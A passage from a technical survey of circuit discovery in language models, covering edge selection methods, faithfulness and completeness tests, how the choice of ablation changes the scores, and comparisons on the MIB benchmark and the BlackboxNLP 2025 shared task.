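The most useful experiment compares the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to generate a red one, and the graph shows that features on the words "stop sign" outweigh those for "white". Mazur and colleagues tried to correct such errors by suppressing the image feature for red together with three text features. They tested each way of choosing the text features on 240 pictures.

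| Choice of the three text features | Right colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None, red feature only | 56.2 percent | 0 percent |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 percent | 21.7 percent |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1 percent | 13.8 percent |

The graph's advantage over the third method in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. Using the graph destroyed fewer objects, but only one person judged the pictures, and the difference was smaller when a vision-language model judged them again. The graphs are also much less complete for images than for text. In pruned graphs, features accounted for 84 percent of the input to text features but only 46 percent of the input to image features, and error nodes accounted for another 30 percent of the input to image features.

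## Reducing the graph to a circuit and testing it

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the parts with the most influence on one prompt. Calling a subgraph a circuit is a stronger claim, because a circuit is supposed to carry out a behaviour across many prompts. To find one, researchers score or patch edges over a set of prompts and decide which to keep. They then run the network with the discarded edges set to their values from a reference input and check whether the behaviour persists.

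### Choosing the edges

The simplest rule keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores, usually from EAP or EAP-IG. Because this rule ranks each edge separately, the chosen edges may not connect the input to the output. In the four-node example at x = 2, patching one edge at a time gives effects of size 6 for a → y, 4 each for a → b and b → y, and 2 for x → a. The top three edges therefore leave out x → a, so a stays at 0 and the circuit outputs 0, the same as a circuit with no edges.

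The greedy procedure of Hanna et al. (2024) starts at the output instead and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every edge it keeps therefore leads to the output, but the circuit may not connect to the input. In the four-node example, it adds x → a last, so a three-edge circuit fails in the same way.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests edges inside the shrinking circuit. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it patches in the reference value and removes the edge for good if:

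KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

Here KL is the divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. The resulting circuit can depend on the order of testing. If either of two edges is enough to carry a signal, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with the top-k rule on a copying task. In four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy. The same number of edges chosen by EAP-IG score recovered 2 to 15 percent, and the top-k rule needed two to five times as many edges to recover half. But ACDC needs far more computation. The whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours.

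A third approach adjusts all the edges together. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1, where 1 passes on the original value and 0 the reference value. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. This avoids ACDC's dependence on the order of testing, but each new behaviour needs its own optimisation.

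Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single search procedure for many behaviours. The search begins with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that have the highest EAP-IG scores, out of about 32,000. At each step, a small network called the policy chooses whether to stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cut every remaining edge out of one node. Reinforcement learning rewards each step by how much it raises:

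Φ = w × (1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of the K candidate edges left in the circuit, f is the circuit's faithfulness, τ is the target faithfulness, and w and λ are fixed weights. If w is 1 and λ is 10, cutting 300 of the 3,000 candidate edges adds 0.1, but if the cut leaves faithfulness 0.02 below the target, the penalty of 0.2 outweighs that gain.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks and tested it on seven new tasks. On one, a simple syllogism, the unchanged policy found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After a little extra training on that task, it found a circuit of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92. Across the six new tasks with published circuits, the unchanged policy's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components named by earlier researchers. But a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with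 less computation, and the policy cannot recover an edge that the first selection left out.

### Separate edges for each token position

Most automated methods either keep an edge at every token position or remove it everywhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so the search misses it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions outranks an edge that scores 8 at the only position where it matters.

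Haklay and colleagues measured the first error by ranking GPT-2 small's edges on the IOI task twice, once letting scores cancel between positions and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for lists from different samples of the data. The second error was about the same size.

PEAP gives each edge a separate score at each position and adds edges that cross between positions through attention. To score a crossing edge, it patches one query, key or value vector and, like AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly before using the gradient. On sentences about years, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were equally faithful.

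Positions are harder to match when sentences differ in length. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that labels spans of text by their role. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labeled the subject, so their edges share a score. Schemas written by a language model led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

### Faithfulness

The usual measure of faithfulness is:

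faithfulness = (circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" is the full model's output measure on the original input, "corrupt" is the same measure on the reference input, and "circuit" is the measure when only the circuit's edges carry the original signal. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the original input and 0.5 on the reference input. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.9 scores 2.4/3 = 0.8, and one with a logit difference of 4.1 scores 3.6/3 = 1.2.

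A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, usually because it leaves out nodes that work against that answer. So the circuit with a score of 1.2 is no closer to the model than the one with 0.8. In the four-node example, a circuit with only x → a → y outputs 6 where the network outputs 2, so its faithfulness is 3. Khadka's version of the score is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut. It can't exceed 1 because a departure from the model in either direction lowers it.

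Researchers also have to decide how much faithfulness to require, and this choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one on ordinary text and the other on text with embeddings altered to cause errors. Both got more than 99 percent of IOI sentences right. The table shows the smallest circuit size tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

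| Faithfulness | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, training on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 percent | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 percent | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70 percent, but at 95 percent its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. This larger circuit contains about half of all the edges in the graph, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour happens.

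### Circuit completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore defined two further tests. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference, and let C∖K be the circuit without the nodes in a set K. Circuit completeness requires the following gap to be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

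In the four-node example, the backup node c takes over when a is removed. At x = 2, a circuit of a and b outputs 2, as the full network does, so it is perfectly faithful. But when a is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the full network still outputs 2, which shows that the circuit is missing c.

Minimality requires every node v in the circuit to matter under some condition. For each v there must be a set K of other circuit nodes that makes this difference large:

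|F(C∖(K and v)) − F(C∖K)|

Node c passes this test with K = {a}, so it belongs in the circuit even though removing it alone changes nothing.

Checking every set K is impractical for a circuit of 26 heads, which has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The IOI circuit passed the checks with the first two kinds of set and failed with the third. For minimality, they found a set K for each head such that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original size, which is a low threshold.

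They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. It was more faithful than the larger circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46. But removing random sets of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests both which parts belong to a circuit and what each part is supposed to compute. The researcher states what information each node carries, then replaces its activation with one from another input that matches on that information. For instance, if a head is supposed to record only the position of the repeated name, its output can come from any sentence with the repeated name in that position. For nodes that supposedly don't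 matter, the researcher uses activations from random inputs. These replacements are repeated back along every path, and if the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. A full test is often impractical because there are too many paths.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these tests depend on how the researcher disables the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including whether to replace nodes or edges, what values to replace them with and whether to treat token positions separately. The seven published studies it reviews each used a different combination.

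Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. The original score of 87 percent came from replacing whole nodes with their averages at particular positions. Replacing edges instead, which matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit, gave a median score well over 100 percent. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Wang and colleagues might have added or dropped different heads if they had seen these other scores.

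The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Averaging the differences first gives 1.8/2.05, or 88 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 600 percent, which average to 338 percent. On the real IOI sentences, the second method also gave much higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit and the model therefore disagree on many sentences, even though the first method gives a good score.

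Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to explain which name the model picks. Neither circuit is wrong, but their scores measure performance on different tasks.

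### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements of a good score with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence. On a random example, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence. With the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
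- Minimality. Removing any edge of the circuit should change its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To find out what an irrelevant edge does, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Researchers had built two of these into networks, and the other four came from trained transformers.

| Test | Two built-in circuits | Induction | IOI | Years | Python documentation |
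|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit fails if it does better than the model on 90 of 100 examples, however small each difference is. Passing means only that the data did not reveal a departure from the ideal, which is more likely with a small sample. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove 20 percent of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model. They also compared the circuits with random ones and found that all of them were far from random, so the published circuits contain real structure along with unnecessary parts.

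### Many circuits for one mechanism

A circuit might also be one of many that would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 for small networks that compute logical functions. They listed every possible explanation and found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and more of both as the networks grew. In a second study that year, they found that gradient scores vary greatly between inputs. Citing both studies, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs in language models.

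The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

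In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 percent of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the same model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Edges supposedly specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the shared edges and the full circuits.

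Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other runs' test data. This is probably because several edges can do the same job, so tiny differences in the data determine which one ACDC keeps.

A failure to find separate mechanisms is convincing only if the tests could have found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same circuit-finding procedure then found little overlap between the circuits for the two rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

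In the main experiment, edges did have a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points when tested on their own band. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method because it disappeared when they set activations to zero. This evidence is weak for the larger models, because their accuracy fell close to chance under zero ablation, leaving little room for a difference to show. Their circuits also ignore token positions, so the bands could still differ in ways this study couldn't detect.

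The same study shows that a common shortcut exaggerates faithfulness. Many researchers keep all of a node's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. For the edges common to all conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Proofs and consistent selection

Testing a circuit on a finite set of inputs leaves the inputs in between unchecked. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) covers whole regions of inputs, using software that proves properties of neural networks. It gives the network and the circuit a shared input and proves that their outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ everywhere in the region. A second version fixes the circuit's input and lets the values patched into the rest of the network vary over everything they could be for inputs in the region.

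In the four-node example, the circuit x → a → y with b held at 0 matches the network exactly for x from 0 to 1. Above 1, the two differ by 4(x − 1). For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest difference is 0.4, so the circuit is guaranteed to stay within δ = 0.4 of the network on that range, but not within δ = 0.3. Testing only x = 0.9 and x = 1 would have found no difference.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the six node values, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node 1 copies x₂, nodes 2 and 3 copy x₁, nodes 4 and 5 compute x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 is always 0. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂.

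| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Node 1 |

A single pass through the graph, like ACDC's, guarantees only that the search comes across a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until no single removal is possible guarantees a locally minimal one, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the graph's size. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that could mean about a billion checks, and each proof is slow. Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image networks of the kind that verification researchers use, and the resulting circuits were much more robust than those found by ordinary sampling.

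A proof that a circuit matches the network on every possible input does not rule out other circuits that also match it. In the XOR example, node 1 alone and nodes 2 and 4 together both match the network on every input, though they compute the answer in different ways.

*Beyond Patching* addresses instability between prompts. For each example, Zhang and colleagues average the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases, so that effects of the exact wording tend to cancel. Within each layer's attention heads or MLP matrices, they then find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the variation in these gradients. They score each unit by multiplying how closely the gradients in its block agree across examples by how much of the shared directions lies in that unit's weights. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring heads all belonged to the known circuit.

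Consistency is useful, but a method could consistently select the wrong heads. The scores include only a head's value and output matrices, not its queries or keys. The method also ranks whole units instead of edges, and Zhang and colleagues still evaluate the ranking by patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

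### Networks with known circuits

Researchers need networks with known circuits to check whether a method finds the right one. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. The two built-in circuits that passed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr.

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the edge's value from another input changes nothing, so the edge isn't part of the circuit under that test. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the edge is essential under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit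 as correct but searched with values from other inputs, and all three methods they compared seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues searched over edges with all three methods, using the same ablation that defined the correct circuit, each method recovered it perfectly.

Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. For example, there is no reason for a compiled network to contain backup heads or several routes for one signal. InterpBench (2024) narrows this gap with a collection of small transformers, each trained to contain a chosen circuit. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs and requires the output to change exactly as it would in the intended algorithm. Nodes outside the circuit are trained to have no effect on the output when swapped. The weights come from gradient descent, as in ordinary models, but this second requirement removes much of the redundancy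 that makes ordinary circuits hard to identify.

Success on these networks therefore shows that a method works when there is one clear answer. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because a method that fails here is unlikely to do better on a harder problem. But success here is little help in deciding which method to trust on ordinary models. Three methods agreed perfectly on the Tracr networks, while ACDC and EAP-IG shared only 28 to 60 percent of their combined edges in the Pythia models.

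### A checklist for judging a circuit

Software now makes it practical to run several of these checks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostic tests and matched baselines for comparison. A reader can judge a claimed circuit by these points:

1. The report states the reference input, the output measure and the ablation. If the circuit consists of edges or specifies token positions, the test does too.
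2. The faithfulness score comes from examples that played no part in the search. The report shows how it varies between examples and treats scores above 1 as errors.
3. The circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.
4. It does much better than random circuits of the same size, and the main conclusion holds at other thresholds.
5. Removing the circuit from the full model eliminates the behaviour.
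6. The researchers have searched for sets of nodes whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently, and have not relied only on random sets.
7. No edge, and preferably no pair of edges, can go without a loss of faithfulness.
8. Repeated searches on new samples find the same core. If two circuits supposedly represent different mechanisms, each one fails on the other's task.
9. The explanation of what each part does correctly predicts the results of swapping activations or changing the input.

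## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

A circuit's score depends on the task, the reference input and the ablation, so scores from studies that chose these differently can't be used to rank methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes all three in advance. Its circuit localization track compares methods for finding the nodes or edges that matter for a task. A second track compares methods for finding a particular concept inside an activation.

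### Tasks, models and test sets

The circuit track has four tasks, each with a matched reference input for every prompt.

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the reference input | Models in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives the object | A third name replaces the repeated one | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | The two numbers | Llama |
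| MCQA | Pick an object's colour, which the question states, from four choices | The order or the labels of the choices | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC | Answer a school science question with four choices | The order or the labels of the choices | Gemma (Easy set), Llama (Easy and Challenge sets) |

Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added two less studied tasks so that a method tuned to familiar tasks would not look better than it is. They left out pairings of model and task where the model does badly, such as GPT-2 small on MCQA, where it answers only 6 percent of the questions correctly. This leaves 11 pairings. They trained a fifth model using InterpBench's approach, and it contains a known, simplified IOI circuit.

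Anyone can download the training, validation and public test sets. A second test set is hidden, and researchers upload their circuits or edge scores for testing on it. The IOI sentences in the hidden set use names and objects that do not occur in the public training and test sets. Most of the test sets have about 600 to 1,200 examples, but those for MCQA have only 50.

### Two measures of a method

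Researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes, as Mueller and colleagues point out. Some want the parts of a model that help it do the task, and others want every part with a strong effect, including parts that work against the right answer. The benchmark therefore has two measures. Both use the faithfulness f of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If k is the share of edges in the circuit, then:

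circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k)

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area under |1 − f(k)|

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Because scores are averaged over circuit sizes, the comparison doesn't depend on where a researcher cuts off the list of edges. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR by adding the edges with the highest signed scores first, and for CMD by starting with the largest absolute scores.

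The four-node example shows how much the measures can differ. At x = 2, the edge effects are 6 for a → y, 2 for x → a, and −4 each for a → b and b → y. The table gives the circuit's faithfulness after each edge is added.

| Order of edges | 0 edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed score first | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| Largest absolute score first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

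The signed order completes the direct path with its second edge, which raises faithfulness to 3. It scores much higher on CPR than the absolute order but worse on CMD, which counts faithfulness above 1 as an error. The absolute order's circuits output 0 until the last edge is added, so a method can beat another on CMD without having found a smaller circuit that works.

Both measures give large circuits most of the weight, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a method can find a very small circuit. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges take up half of the range of k, while those with fewer than 1 percent take up only a hundredth. A method that recovered nothing with up to 10 percent of the edges and everything from 20 percent upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.15, a respectable score in the results below.

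### Which methods lead

The table gives CMD on the public test sets. "Nodes" means attribution patching with integrated gradients for nodes instead of edges.

| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | Nodes | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
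| IOI, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
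| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG over inputs performs best on average on both measures. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP is tiny and depends on IOI in Qwen, without which plain EAP would be slightly ahead. The evidence from CPR is stronger. EAP-IG over inputs averages 1.56, compared with 1.30 for the version over activations and 0.93 for EAP, and it has the highest or joint highest score in 6 of the 11 pairings. But a high CPR doesn't mean a close match, since a perfect match would score 1 and EAP-IG over inputs scores 3.20 for IOI in Gemma.

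Information flow routes do worse than random selection in three pairings and only a little better in several others. The method uses neither the reference input nor the answer under study, so its poor results on a test built around both are unsurprising.

The benchmark puts node methods at a disadvantage because it counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, so a few nodes use up the allowance of a small circuit. To reduce this disadvantage, Mueller and colleagues scored single entries of each node's output, each of which counts as a small fraction of the node's edges. Node circuits still had much higher CMD than edge circuits. On MCQA, however, the node method had the highest CPR of any method in Gemma and Llama (1.71 and 1.87), so the methods again rank differently on the two measures.

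Surprisingly, exact edge patching, which measures the effects that EAP only estimates, did well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen. It was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30, but in Qwen its CMD was 0.49 on IOI and 0.36 on MCQA. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. If the second explanation is right, a more accurate estimate of each edge's own effect won't necessarily produce a better circuit. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) learns a mask over all the edges together, but it did not come first either. Its CMD on IOI was 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen, and its CMD on MCQA in Qwen was 0.20.

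The methods also differ greatly in how much compute they need. Mueller and colleagues ran the inputs version of EAP-IG at five points and the activations version at five points per layer. They excluded runs that would take more than a week, which ruled out exact patching in Gemma and Llama. For the larger models, UGS needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics card has, even when processing one example at a time.

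The methods rank differently on the model with a known circuit. Each method's score here is the probability that it rates a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP-IG over activations scores highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG over inputs and information flow routes both score 0.71, and exact patching scores 0.28, below the 0.44 from assigning scores at random. These results don't confirm the others, but they come from one small six-layer network and can't overturn them.

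Most CMD scores hardly changed on the hidden test sets. But on ARC Challenge, the CPR of EAP-IG over inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to the 0.25 for random selection, so its public score on that task is unreliable for ranking methods.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

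Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, combined existing methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores. The hybrid averages the parallel ensemble's three sets of scores with those from Edge Pruning.

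Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to choose edges from them. Some edges' scores change sign between samples of the data, so the team recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. They also tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy construction with an exact optimisation.

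The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the embeddings to the logits. The table shows CPR for the three pairings that all the teams attempted.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
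| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble did best on CPR, but the team tested it only on these three pairings, in the two smallest models. Better edge selection had a higher CPR than EAP-IG over inputs in seven of the nine pairings tested. On CMD it did better in three, tied in three and did worse in three, once by a wide margin (0.45 against 0.14 for MCQA in Llama). Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping unstable edges acts as regularization because it removes strong but inconsistent effects. They find no clear winner and did not compare running times.

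Arad and colleagues label their tables as results on the hidden test set, but the rows for the older methods match Mueller and colleagues' public scores. The old and new methods may therefore have been tested on different examples, which makes the smaller gains doubtful.

### Claims from 2026

EAP-IG is still the usual baseline to beat, and *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default. Few newer comparisons match the benchmark's conditions closely enough for their results to be added to its ranking.

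*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses RelP instead of the ordinary gradient in EAP and EAP-IG over inputs, and takes the older methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. The tasks and the ablation are therefore the same, but the comparison covers only Llama 3.1 models and one metric, CMD.

*Circuit Fingerprints* uses the benchmark's prompts for IOI and MCQA, its own prompts for a third task, and models from four families. It claims only that its results are comparable to those of EAP-IG. Its CPR scores for EAP-IG lie between 0.95 and 1.50, but Mueller and colleagues' IOI scores for the same method all exceed 1.6, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

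Zhang and Wang evaluated their second-order correction by its error against exact patching and by how well it recovered known heads, not by CPR or CMD. Exact patching itself did badly for Qwen, so approximating it more closely does not guarantee a better rank on the benchmark. *Beyond Patching* shares only one model with the benchmark, GPT-2 small.

The strongest evidence against EAP-IG comes from a copying task outside the benchmark, where Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it recovered far less of the model's accuracy than ACDC did with the same number of edges. Mueller and colleagues' results do not include ACDC. The two findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues compare circuits at the size of the circuit ACDC produced, while Mueller and colleagues average over all sizes, with most of the weight on large circuits.

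### What the rankings leave out

Each task is short and has a single right answer and a closely matched reference input. Mueller and colleagues chose matched inputs because patching from them gives each component a value it would take on a real input. They fixed the pairs because the choice of reference largely defines the task. They left examples out of the prompt because learning from examples is a separate behaviour that is hard to distinguish from the task itself. These choices are sound, but they make the benchmark a poor guide to how the methods perform on long answers or open-ended text, where a matched input may not exist.

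The largest model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Mueller and colleagues wanted a range of sizes, families and abilities, including models that researchers already study. They accept that any selection will be incomplete. The results give some reason to expect rankings to change with the model, since EAP-IG over activations did well on IOI in all four models but did much worse than plain EAP on ARC in Llama.

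The main results use whole heads and MLPs, or single entries of their outputs, as nodes, so the rankings do not cover attribution graphs built from learned features. Mueller and colleagues left the choice of features to the second track so that each problem would be easier to evaluate, and they acknowledge that better features could lead to better circuits. In that track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary activation entries. For example, when the concept was the position of the right answer on MCQA in Gemma, interventions on selected autoencoder features gave the expected output 51 percent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63 percent for selected activation entries. That result concerns known concepts and does not test whether transcoder graphs trace a computation correctly.

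A more serious objection is that methods can score better on the benchmark by resembling its test. The benchmark scores a circuit by patching the discarded edges with values from the reference input, and EAP estimates the effect of that same patch. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead, its mean CMD worsened from 0.08 to 0.19. They expected this because the first version is closer to the evaluation. In the model with a known circuit, where the score compares edges with the true circuit, the version with averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). Some of EAP's advantage therefore probably comes from using the same ablation as the test. That cannot explain all of it, since exact patching uses the same ablation and still did much worse in Qwen.

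The benchmark also has no automatic test of circuit completeness for ordinary models, so a method can score well while missing backup nodes. Mueller and colleagues considered removing the circuit and testing what remains, but rejected this because removing only part of a circuit can destroy the behaviour.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "training" means fitting new parameters, such as a transcoder or a mask. CMD figures are averages over the 11 pairings unless the table names a task.

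| Method | Quantity | Cost | Reference input? | Training? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | Length of a layer's update relative to the stream | One forward pass | No | No | Shows where signals grow or fade, but size does not determine importance |
| Activation patching | Total effect of a node | One run per node | Yes | No | Exact for the chosen patch, but can miss backups |
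| Path patching | Effect along chosen edges or paths | At least one run per edge or path | Yes | No | Found the main IOI heads, but the circuit misses most of the model's errors |
| Direct logit attribution | Direct contribution to a logit | One forward pass | No | No | Adds up exactly with normalisation frozen, but omits effects through later nodes |
| RelP | Estimated total effect | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes | No | Correlation with patching on IOI of 0.96 to 0.99 in GPT-2 small, 0.55 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B |
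| Information flow routes | Share of a sum, by size | One forward pass | No | No | CMD 0.61, against 0.72 for random selection |
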